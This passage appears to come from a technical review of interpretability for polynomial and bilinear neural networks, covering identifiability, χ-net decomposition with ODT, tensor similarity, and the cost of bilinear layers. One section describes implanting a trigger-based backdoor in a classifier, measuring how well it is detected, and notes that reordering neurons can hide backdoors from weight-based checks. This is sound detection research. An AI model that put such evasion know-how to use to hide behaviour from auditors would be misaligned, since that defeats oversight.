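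Even when only finitely many networks compute a function, there can be more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two inputs and the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the squares, and squares those. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, uses the results to compute x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and obtains the second output by subtraction. The two networks agree on every input, but an interpreter would explain them differently. The team conjectures that such cases are exceptional. Massarenti and Mella proved this for networks with at least two outputs and a power of at least 2d − 1 in each layer, where d is the layer's width, but a layer of width 256 would then need a power of at least 511.

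For polynomials other than pure powers, Kohn and colleagues settled identifiability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and reduced the deep case to a conjecture. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) reports that Chang and Hendi have since proved identifiability for deep networks if the polynomial's degree is high enough. The bound it quotes for the degree is above 650,000 at width 256. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) describes the overall structure of redundancies in ReLU networks as poorly understood.

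Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the problem much easier. Dahlgren and colleagues' smallest example has one input x and two squaring layers with weights a and b. The first layer produces x + a²x², and the second adds b² times the square of that. The coefficients of x², x³ and x⁴ are then

c₂ = a² + b², c₃ = 2a²b², c₄ = a⁴b²

If neither weight is zero, a² = 2c₄/c₃ and b² = c₃²/(4c₄), so the function determines both weights up to sign. c₃ and c₄ also determine c₂, so these functions lie on a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients.

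For squaring networks without biases, Dahlgren and colleagues proved the same result for every depth and every constant width. Almost all weights are recoverable up to the sign of each neuron's incoming weights. The neurons can no longer be reordered, because the skip connection ties each one to a particular coordinate. With biases, their proof requires a degree of at least 3, so it does not cover squaring.

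The networks in use differ from those in the theorems in a more basic way, because a bilinear neuron multiplies two different weighted sums, u and v. A product is a difference of two squares, so the layer is equivalent to a squaring layer with twice as many neurons, in which the outgoing weights of each pair of squares are equal and opposite. Weights with this constraint occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a theorem about almost all weights may not apply to them. The squares are also not unique, since multiplying u by a nonzero number s and dividing v by s changes the squares but not the product. An interpreter could at best recover the products, which none of these theorems guarantees.

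Theorems that hold for "almost all weights" may also not apply to trained networks, because training does not choose weights at random. The theorems often exclude the simple structures that interpreters hope to find, such as unused neurons or low-rank matrices. In another of Dahlgren and colleagues' examples, two layers with skip connections change only the second coordinate, with the first layer adding α²x₁² and the second adding β²x₁². The network's output depends only on the sum α² + β², so its behaviour cannot show how much each layer contributes.

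## The χ-net, a three-layer classifier analysed as one tensor

The full tensor of a deep polynomial network is usually too large to write down, but researchers can still decompose it. Thomas Dooms, Ward Gauderis, Geraint Wiggins and José Oramas did this for a three-layer image classifier in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They call their stack of bilinear layers a χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network". They rank the directions in every layer by how much each contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Decomposing one layer at a time, as researchers did with the language model and the maze agent, can show what a layer computes but not whether later layers use it.

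### Unfolding the network into a tree

A χ-net starts with a linear embedding and ends with a linear map to the class scores. Each bilinear layer in between copies its input and feeds both copies to a function f(p, q) that is linear in each argument when the other is fixed. Copying is therefore the only nonlinear step in the network.

All the copying of the input can happen before the first layer. Two layers compute f₂(f₁(x, x), f₁(x, x)), which uses four copies of x. Replacing the copies with four separate vectors gives f₂(f₁(p, q), f₁(r, s)), which is linear in each vector. Three layers need eight vectors. A function that is linear in each of its vectors is equivalent to a linear map on all the products that take one coordinate from each vector. So after the embedding, a three-layer χ-net is a linear map applied to products of eight coordinates. At width 256 there are 256⁸, or about 1.8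 × 10¹⁹, such products, counting different orders separately.

Nobody has to store this map in full, because it is a tensor network, a large array made of small arrays joined along shared indices. The network is a tree with the map to the scores at its root, followed by one copy of the third layer, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the embedding. Copies of the same layer share weights.

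Because the network is a tree, with no loops, cutting any connection splits it into a part below the cut and a part above it, linked only by the vector that passed through the connection. The whole tensor can therefore be arranged as a matrix, with the part below the cut along one side and the part above it along the other. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of this matrix gives a singular value to every direction in the cut connection. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) notes that the method assumes a tree but can give meaningful results in other networks.

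### The ODT algorithm

The matrix at each cut is far too large for an ordinary SVD. The team's algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), finds the same singular values from the small arrays. It first symmetrises each layer, so that swapping the layer's two inputs has no effect, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Orthogonalise each layer, from the embedding upwards. Flatten the layer into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. Factor this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Keep Q as the new layer and move R into the next layer, where it multiplies both inputs. By the end, everything that is not orthonormal has moved into the map to the scores.
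2. Compute a Gram matrix G for each connection, from the scores downwards. At the top, G = U^T U, where U is the map to the scores. At each lower connection, G_jj' = Σ Q_ljk H_ll' Q_l'j'k, summed over k, l and l', where Q is the layer just above the connection and H is the Gram matrix one level up. The rest of the tree drops out, because an orthonormal layer multiplied by its transpose gives the identity.
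3. Diagonalise each G. Its eigenvectors are the directions to rank, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the whole tensor's singular values at that connection.
4. Truncate each connection by keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and rewrite the layers above and below it in terms of those directions.

This ranking can differ from the one given by an SVD of each layer. Suppose one layer computes a = 10x₁² and b = x₂², and the next computes 0.001a² + b², so the output is 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. An SVD of the first layer gives singular values of 10 for x₁² and 1 for x₂², so it ranks x₁² higher. ODT moves the factor of 10 into the next layer, where it is squared, and the coefficients there become 0.1 and 1. The Gram matrix then has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so ODT ranks x₂² higher. Dropping x₁² removes about 1 per cent of the tensor's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries),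 compared with 99 per cent for x₂².

A three-layer tree has 15 connections, but those at the same level are identical, so four eigendecompositions are enough. For L layers of width h, the algorithm takes on the order of L·h⁴ steps. Memory is the tighter limit, because each flattened layer has h³ entries, which is about 17 million at width 256 and 69 billion at the width of LLaMA-3-8B. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later used a related recursion, which runs upwards from the inputs, to compare two models.

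### What the error bound guarantees

ODT also comes with an error bound, which the team took from earlier work on tree-shaped tensors. In the version by Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, the squared singular values discarded at each connection may add up to at most a fraction ε²/N of the total, where N is the number of connections. The truncated tensor T' then satisfies

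‖T − T'‖ ≤ ε ‖T‖

For an L-layer χ-net, N = 2^(L+1) − 1, which is 15 for three layers. With a target error of 10 per cent, each cut in the three-layer network may discard only about 0.07 per cent of the squared norm.

The χ-net paper states a weaker condition that does not guarantee this. It uses the Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix, which sums the fourth powers of the singular values instead of their squares. Suppose the Gram matrix at the top connection has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01. Dropping the hundred small ones removes half the tensor's squared norm, a relative error of 0.71. But they make up only 1 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues, so for a three-layer network the paper's condition would give an error bound of 0.39. Using the condition from Grelier and colleagues fixes this. The paper's accuracy results are unaffected because they come from direct measurements.

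Even the correct bound applies to the weights, not the predictions. In the example above, ODT would drop 0.1x₁⁴ first, but if typical inputs had x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, that term would contribute 8.1 to the output and the other term only 1. The team leaves a bound on the classifier's loss to future work and is also looking at ways to include data statistics in the decomposition.

The ranking and the number of directions also depend on how a network computes its function, because ODT symmetrises each layer but not the whole tensor. A network that computes x₁²x₂² by multiplying x₁² by x₂² needs two equally strong directions between its layers, while a network that squares x₁x₂ needs only one. This dependence is reasonable for studying a particular network's mechanism.

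### Results on house numbers

The team trained its χ-net on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder to classify than MNIST. The images were greyscale, with added Gaussian noise. The network had three bilinear layers of width 256 with biases, and reached about 85 per cent accuracy on test images.

ODT could remove about 70 per cent of the directions without reducing accuracy, and about 90 per cent with only a small drop. The loss, which also measures how confident the network is in its predictions, dipped after about 90 per cent were removed. The team is unsure why, but one hypothesis is that the network has a core that generalises well and a long tail of accidental correlations. Removing part of the tail could upset the balance, while removing all of it would help.

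The team also calculated an effective number of dimensions for each connection, a count in which directions with small singular values carry little weight.

| Connection | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Part of the contrast arises because the network has only ten scores, so at most ten directions can matter at the last connection, whatever the network has learned. An SVD of layer 3 alone cannot take this limit into account.

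The first two connections have such low numbers mainly because of the constant input that supplies the biases. In the unfolded tree, a purely linear term multiplies one input coordinate by seven copies of the constant, so the constant would account for seven eighths of the term's squared norm at a connection at the bottom of the tree. Without the constant, the team found about 14 effective dimensions in every layer, which they think reflects the data. The last connection must be an exception, since it is limited to ten. Fourteen is a better figure to compare with the layerwise SVD, and the difference is still large.

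However, fourteen directions may not be enough for full accuracy. If the cuts are spread evenly, removing 70 per cent leaves about 77 directions in each connection, and removing 90 per cent leaves about 26. Accuracy has already dropped slightly at 90 per cent, so the weaker directions evidently matter a little in combination. The team compared the singular values from the two methods, but not the model's accuracy after each method had removed the same number of directions, which would have been the most direct test of the global ranking.

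### Readable digits from nearly linear layers

After diagonalisation, the rows of the embedding look like edge detectors and rough digits when displayed as images. The interaction matrices of the first two layers have few large entries, and about 90 per cent of their norm comes from interactions with the constant, which produce the linear terms. The first two layers therefore mostly add patterns, and most of the multiplication between different patterns happens in the third. ODT isolated the constant as a separate direction automatically.

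The team used this structure to produce an image for each digit. They took the top eigenvector of the third layer's interaction matrix for that digit's score and traced it back to the pixels through the linear terms of the lower layers. The resulting images look like typical digits. The team also used such images to explain individual predictions. In one example, an image of a 3 strongly matched a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to slightly below the score for 3.

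The eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer give the score exactly, but these images leave out part of it, because tracing back through the linear terms ignores the quadratic terms in the first two layers. The team did not report how well the network classifies without those quadratic terms. The 90 per cent figure does not show this, because it measures weights rather than effects on real images.

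Most of the χ-net's accuracy on SVHN seems to require only one round of multiplication. A linear model reached 23 per cent, a χ-net with one bilinear layer reached 83.8 per cent, and one with three layers reached 85.4 per cent. The two extra layers added only 1.6 points, which fits the finding that two of the three layers are nearly linear.

ODT therefore showed that the three-layer network behaves much like a single-layer one, a useful finding that the layerwise SVD did not show. But this is little evidence that people could interpret a network whose early layers rely heavily on multiplication, like the deep circuits of Cohen and colleagues, which compute functions that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can. Tracing eigenvectors back through the linear terms of such a network would leave out most of the computation. The team acknowledges that deeper models may have complex interactions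 across layers that are harder to interpret.

According to CompInterp, the team's online tutorial, stacking even a few layers also makes training very unstable, because the length of an activation can grow with the square of the previous layer's. The SVHN model controlled this growth by dividing activations by an average length, which is fixed after training and can be absorbed into the weights. The tutorial explains that a fixed divisor fails when lengths vary too much between inputs, and that networks that rely heavily on multiplication instead divide each activation by its own length. Dividing this way is not a polynomial operation, so the tree would no longer describe the whole network exactly.

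### Is the accuracy equal?

In the abstract, the team claims that χ-nets retain "equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. The appendix is more cautious and refers to near parity. Its comparison with ReLU networks on SVHN supports the more cautious wording:

| Bilinear or ReLU layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
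| Difference in points | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The χ-net is less accurate than a ReLU network at every depth. With three layers, it makes about 15 per cent more mistakes, and it needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a network that can be analysed with linear algebra. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues nevertheless promise "deep interpretability without compromise" in their slides for *Introducing χ-nets*. The tutorial, however, acknowledges that χ-nets do worse when data are scarce, because ReLU networks keep improving over many passes through the same data while χ-nets level off sooner.

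### Explanations as short, faithful decompositions

ODT finds directions that contribute a lot to the tensor, but they are not necessarily good explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) proposed a general way to judge explanations. They treat an explanation as a decomposition of a network into connected parts, each with a description that people can understand. A description based on the network's structure must agree with one based on what the parts compute.

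They judge explanations by faithfulness and description length. A faithful explanation contains enough detail to reconstruct what each part computes, to within a tolerance the user chooses. The best explanation is the faithful one with the shortest description in bits. This length has two components. The representation cost covers the parts and their connections, and a computer can calculate it. The interpretation cost covers relating the parts to human concepts, and depends on the reader.

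Compressive refinement means rewriting a network to lower the representation cost without changing its function. By their criterion, this improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation cost.

The worked example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection as 16. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared intermediate step and separate outputs for animal and colour takes 1,824. The colour output does not really use the intermediate step, so removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 and separates the two mechanisms.

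The description can be made even shorter by the same count. Because the classifier is linear, the animal's intermediate step and output can merge into one 2 × 32 matrix, which brings the whole description to 1,136 bits but removes the intermediate step. This is fine if the step was redundant, but it leaves out part of how this particular network identifies animals. The bit count alone doesn't show whether the step can be dropped safely.

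The framework also makes two questions about the χ-net more precise. The first is whether ODT shortens the description. Each original layer has two matrices with about 131,000 weights in total. Keeping 77 directions in each connection reduces this to about 59,000 numbers if the matrices stay separate. However, researchers read the interaction matrices, which have about 231,000 distinct entries per layer when written out in full, more than the original layer had. They are a shorter description only if most of the entries are close enough to zero to leave out.

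It is also unclear how faithful the digit images are, because they leave out the quadratic terms of the first two layers. The framework allows this only if each layer's output stays within the tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues argue that faithful descriptions of the parts together give a faithful description of the whole. This is certain when the descriptions are exact, but approximation errors can grow from layer to layer. If the first layer's output is 1 per cent too large, squaring it gives an error of about 2 per cent, and squaring again gives about 4 per cent.

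Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always improves an explanation if the code used to count bits always gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that are easier to interpret. These might be sparse or low-dimensional, for example. The theorem doesn't establish whether any particular code has this property. They suggest tensor networks as a promising way to implement the framework because faithfulness and description length could both be measured efficiently. But they did not apply the framework to a trained network or test which decompositions people find easier to understand.

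## Comparing two networks by their weights alone

ODT used the tensor of a whole network to rank the directions inside it. Researchers can also compare the tensors of two networks to find out whether further training has changed what a model computes, or whether a simplified copy still behaves like the original. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called tensor similarity.

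### Why outputs and raw weights fall short

The usual way to compare two networks is to run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This misses any difference that those inputs don't trigger, such as one network's response to an unusual pattern absent from the test data.

Comparing weights requires no inputs, but many different sets of weights give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of weight changes that preserve a network's function, uses reordering the neurons in a hidden layer as the standard example. Suppose a layer has two neurons that compute x₁² and x₂², and the output is the first plus twice the second. The neurons' input weights form the identity matrix. Swapping the neurons, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged but moves both 1s off the diagonal. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices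 is zero, the same as for two unrelated directions.

Some measures for ordinary networks avoid this problem but still need inputs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the regions of input space where neurons are active, so reordering and rescaling neurons doesn't affect the result. But it estimates these regions from a sample of inputs, and can miss important differences if the sample covers the input space poorly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tries to answer a looser question, whether two models share an interpretation, without first describing that interpretation.

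An efficient exact test probably doesn't exist for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

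### A cosine between symmetric tensors

Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of two networks' symmetrised tensors A and B:

S(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩.

Symmetrising matters because swapping W and V can change the raw tensor but not the function. For a neuron that computes x₁x₂, the swap moves the matrix's single 1 from entry (1, 2) to entry (2, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0 before symmetrising and 1 afterwards.

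By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨A, B⟩ is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, with equality only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Each polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor, by polarisation, so the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Doubling all of a classifier's scores therefore changes neither the similarity nor any prediction, though it does make the classifier more confident.

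For example, let f = x₁² and g = (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². The matrix F has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while G has a 1 in all four places. Then ⟨F, G⟩ = 1, ‖F‖ = 1 and ‖G‖ = 2, so the similarity is ½.

### The Gaussian version

It isn't obvious what a similarity of ½ means for the networks' behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made the connection through random inputs, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. For two quadratics, the product of the outputs is

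f(x) g(x) = Σ F_ij G_kl x_i x_j x_k x_l

The weights are fixed, so averaging over inputs only requires the average of x_i x_j x_k x_l. A result called Isserlis's theorem gives this as a sum over the three ways of dividing the four indices into pairs. A pairing contributes 1 if the indices within each pair are equal and 0 otherwise. Two of the pairings match the indices of F with those of G, and each adds ⟨F, G⟩ to the total. The third pairs i with j and k with l, which gives the product of the traces (a matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries):

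average of f(x) g(x) = 2⟨F, G⟩ + tr(F) tr(G)

In the example this is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Multiplying out x₁²(x₁ + x₂)² gives the same answer, since x₁⁴ averages 3, x₁²x₂² averages 1 and x₁³x₂ averages 0. The averages of f² and g² are 3 and 12, so the Gaussian similarity is 4/√36, or about 0.67.

This number is exactly the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, computed without running either network. If both networks are scaled so that their average squared output is 1, their average squared difference is 2 − 2S, so a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an average squared difference of 0.02.

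For symmetric tensors, tensor similarity and Gaussian similarity equal 1 for the same pairs of functions, but they can differ for other pairs. For example, x₁² and x₂² have a tensor similarity of 0 but a Gaussian similarity of ⅓, because neither function is ever negative, so their product is positive on average. The difference comes from pairings of indices within each tensor (traces), and there are more of these at higher degrees. At degree 4, the pairings with no internal pairs have a total weight of 24, and those with one internal pair on each side have a total weight of 72. Tensor similarity is therefore a good substitute for Gaussian similarity only if the traces are small or happen to follow the same pattern.

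### The Gram recursion

The full tensor of a deep network is too large to compare entry by entry, so the team used a recursion that uses only ordinary matrices. Like the ODT algorithm of *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, it relies on the network's tree structure, but it starts from the inputs and works through both networks together.

Let W_A, V_A and P_A be the matrices of a layer in network A, and W_B, V_B and P_B those of the corresponding layer in network B. The Gram matrix G starts as the identity. Each layer then updates it in three steps:

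1. Compute W_A G W_B^T, V_A G V_B^T, W_A G V_B^T and V_A G W_B^T.
2. Multiply the first two coordinate by coordinate, do the same with the last two, and average the two results to get a matrix E.
3. Replace G with P_A E P_B^T.

After each layer, the entry of G in row i and column j is the inner product between the tensor for coordinate i of A's activation and the tensor for coordinate j of B's. G starts as the identity because both networks receive the same inputs and different inputs are perpendicular. The averaging in step 2 symmetrises the layer. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of G add up to ⟨A, B⟩. Running the recursion on A with itself and on B with itself gives the norms of A and B.

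The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers, even though the tensor grows exponentially. Reordering the neurons of one network only reorders the rows or columns of E, and the output projection undoes this. Each diagonal entry of the final G belongs to a single output, so the recursion can also compare the networks one output at a time, which the team calls a slice.

For stacked layers, however, the recursion symmetrises only layer by layer, as ODT does, so it doesn't compute exactly the quantity that the guarantee covers. In the earlier example, one network computes x₁²x₂² as x₁² times x₂², and another computes it as the square of x₁x₂. As tensors, x₁² and x₂² are both perpendicular to x₁x₂, so G is zero after the first layer and stays zero. The recursion therefore gives the two networks a similarity of 0, although they agree on every input.

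The team deliberately restricted the symmetrisation, because averaging over all orders of the inputs would destroy the tree and require the full tensor. A result of 1 still guarantees that the functions are the same up to a positive factor, but networks with a lower result may also compute the same function in different ways. This problem does not arise with a single bilinear layer, which three of the team's four experiments use.

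### Forgetting and relearning a digit

The first experiment tests whether the measure responds to a known change. The team trained a classifier with one bilinear layer of 256 neurons on house numbers from SVHN, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and then adding 5 to 9 one at a time. Once all ten digits were included, they continued training on the same data as a control, then removed the 9, and then put it back. Networks often lose a skill when their training data no longer require it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

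Tensor similarity clearly separated the checkpoints (saved copies of the network) trained with 9s from those trained without them. The separation was even clearer in the tensor's slice for 9. After the 9s were removed from training, this slice closely resembled the slice from before the network had seen any 9s, and it was roughly perpendicular to the slices from the stages that included them. Cosine similarity between raw weights and a standard measure of similarity between outputs both showed a much weaker pattern.

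Someone who already suspected that the change involved the digit 9 could have found it more easily by checking accuracy on 9s. The experiment is useful because the right answer was known, and the control shows that the measure does not respond equally to all extra training.

A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. The team trained a second network from a different random start on a different part of SVHN, then compared the change in its tensor from learning the digit 9 with the first network's checkpoints. The similarity fell when the first network forgot the 9 and recovered when the network relearned it. Raw weights are least suited to this kind of comparison because separately trained networks have no common order of neurons.

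### Modular addition after the jump in accuracy

The second network, which had 64 bilinear neurons, learned addition modulo 113 from 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Tensor similarity divided its training into three periods, corresponding to the random start, memorisation of the training pairs and the general solution. Tensor similarity also kept changing after accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped, while the network was still adjusting the frequencies of its waves. Accuracy could not show this change because it was already near its maximum.

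Some of the measured change may not affect any answer, though. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, so a valid input has exactly two 1s among its 226 coordinates, one in each half. The product of two different coordinates from the same half is therefore always zero. These products make up 12,656 of the 25,651 distinct pairs (counting each coordinate's pair with itself), so about half of the polynomial's quadratic coefficients never affect a valid sum. Tensor similarity still counts them in full, because Gaussian inputs make every coordinate nonzero. Tracking the frequencies separately, as the team also did, is a better way to confirm that the solution itself is still changing.

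### An implanted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. To implant one, the team continued training an SVHN classifier on data in which 10 per cent of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96 per cent of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy stayed at 85 per cent on clean training images and 81 per cent on clean test images, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

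The team compared every pair of checkpoints and calculated a separation score for each measure. The score is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

| What is compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
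| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best with the trigger and worst without it. Tensor similarity is the best of the measures that need neither the trigger nor the affected class. The slice for 9 scores higher, but choosing it requires a reason to suspect that digit. The team acknowledges this and says tracing the change to individual outputs would mostly have pointed to 9 anyway. With only ten classes, an auditor could also check every slice.

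Tensor similarity's lead over raw weights is modest, partly because the checkpoints come from a single training run. Neurons keep their places during training, so tensor similarity has little to gain here from ignoring their order. But an attacker could reorder them on purpose. For ordinary language models, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that reordering hidden neurons was enough to hide a backdoor from weight-based methods, and that none of the methods they tested resisted every attack.

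Using tensor similarity this way also requires a trusted copy of the network from before the attack. To treat a score of 0.24 as a sign of an attack, an auditor would need to know how large the score is after further training on clean data.

### A language model over 101 checkpoints

In the last experiment, the team trained a small transformer on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The model has two attention layers, no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters. It uses bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with products. The team saved 101 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training, and compared them using five measures.

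Tensor similarity divided training into clear periods with abrupt transitions, while the other four measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from all the rest. During the same training run, the model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens continued to change, which suggests that there were later changes to detect. But the team did not investigate what happened at the transitions. Unlike the experiment with digits, this one had no known change to compare against, so it's hard to tell whether the extra detail is meaningful.

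One of the four weaker measures, which compared the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs, is a reason for caution. If tensor similarity closely matched behaviour on such inputs, the two measures should have shown similar patterns. One explanation, suggested by the worked example, is that pairings inside each tensor can raise the Gaussian similarity of quite different functions, which would make the later checkpoints look alike. Alternatively, the recursion may have picked up changes in how the two layers divide the computation, and not only changes in the function they compute together.

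### Is verification a solved problem?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their method turns measuring similarity and verifying faithfulness into "a solved algebraic problem". Verifying that an explanation is faithful also means comparing two functions, the explanation's and the network's. Their claim is largely right for a single bilinear layer, where the similarity measure is exact, takes little compute, and does not depend on which weights implement the function.

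It is easy to check whether two polynomial networks compute the same function. Two different polynomials can agree only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so if the networks differ, their outputs on one random Gaussian input will differ with probability 1, apart from rounding errors. This test also works for deep polynomial networks, including the two that compute x₁²x₂² by different routes. It is not reliable for ReLU networks, because two different ReLU networks can agree everywhere except in one small region.

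What tensor similarity adds is a way to grade networks that are not identical, which is the usual situation, and here its value depends on whether Gaussian inputs are a good guide. Let f = x₁² be the original network and suppose that two altered versions compute

g = x₁² + 0.1x₂² and h = x₁² + 5x₂²

The similarity between f and g is 0.995, but on a rare input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, f gives 1 and g gives 11. The similarity between f and h is only about 0.20, but if x₂ is always zero in real data, their outputs will never differ in practice. The similarity score therefore doesn't show how much two networks' outputs will differ on the inputs they actually receive.

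To test how much the choice of inputs matters, the team trained small networks to find the second largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. They then checked whether tensor similarity tracked the similarity of the networks' outputs on those inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was practically never the second largest, so many of the weights had no influence on the result.

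The team concludes that the measure is robust as long as all the weights contribute meaningfully. That condition is easy to meet with four random numbers but often fails in practice. The border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always blank, and half the coefficients in the modular addition network are never used. The ninth distribution may therefore be closer to real data than the other eight.

The definition allows other input distributions, but using them takes a lot of computation. An exact version for one bilinear layer needs the average of every product of four inputs, which for MNIST's 784 pixels means about 16 billion averages. These averages would also have to come from a dataset, so the comparison could again miss behaviour that the dataset does not cover. Whoever chooses the metric has to decide how to weigh realistic inputs against unfamiliar ones.

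Even a method that reliably detects a change does not explain it. A slice shows which output changed, and subtracting two tensors isolates the change, but neither describes it in terms people can understand. For the backdoor, a natural next step would be to subtract the interaction matrix for 9 before the attack from the one after it, and look for the diamond among the eigenvectors of the difference.

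All of this applies only to polynomial models, which the team names as the main limitation. Something similar may be possible for ordinary networks if approximate answers are good enough. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs from the weights alone, by tracking approximate statistics of the activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, this gave a lower squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also used the method to train one network to imitate another, which requires an estimate of how far apart their outputs are. However, the networks they analysed had random weights, and the structure that training adds could make the approximations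 much less accurate.

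## What it costs to build language models from polynomial layers

Exact methods such as ODT and tensor similarity work only on polynomial models, so their practical value depends on whether anyone would use such a model. On house numbers, the χ-net was about 2 points less accurate than a ReLU network of the same depth. In language models, making the MLPs bilinear lowers performance only slightly, but the effect of replacing attention as well is much less certain.

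### Leaving out the gate's nonlinear function

Shazeer made the first careful comparison in 2020, training transformers to fill in missing passages of web text and varying only the MLPs. Gated and bilinear layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he gave them 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation equal.

He measured log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. He then fine-tuned each model on question answering (SQuAD) and two collections of language tasks (GLUE and SuperGLUE), where higher scores are better. In the table, ReGLU, SwiGLU and GEGLU are gated layers whose gates use ReLU, Swish and GELU, respectively. Swish and GELU are smooth functions similar to ReLU.

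| Layer | Log-perplexity | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

The bilinear model's log loss was 0.029 lower than the ReLU model's and 0.015 higher than that of the best gated model. The second gap means the bilinear model gave the correct token about 1.5 per cent less probability on average than the best gated model did. The fine-tuning scores are too noisy to rank the layers reliably.

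The comparison between bilinear and ReGLU layers is the most informative, because they differ only in the ReLU on one branch. Adding the ReLU improved log-perplexity by 0.003, no more than the typical difference between repeated runs. Most of the advantage of gated layers over plain ReLU layers therefore seems to come from multiplying two weighted sums, which a bilinear layer also does.

Pearce and colleagues later compared the layers in a 6-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) was 1.337 for bilinear layers, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6 per cent fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336 in the same order.

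The 6 per cent increase in data is probably a more durable figure than the difference in time. Each neuron in that model takes about 1,500 multiplications, so applying one more function adds almost no arithmetic. The extra time comes mostly from how the software runs that step, and the team acknowledges that a more efficient implementation could change the result. Developers with plenty of data may not mind needing 6 per cent more, but they may not recover the time it takes to train on it.

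### Converting a trained model

Pearce and colleagues also tried to avoid training from scratch. SwiGLU's gate uses the function

Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

Most models use β = 1. At β = 0 the function is x/2, and the layer is bilinear apart from a factor of ½ that the weights can absorb. One can therefore lower β to zero in a trained model and continue training until its performance recovers.

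The team did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. In the workshop paper, setting β to zero immediately worked as well as lowering it gradually. To account for the change of dataset, the team also fine-tuned the original model with its gates unchanged.

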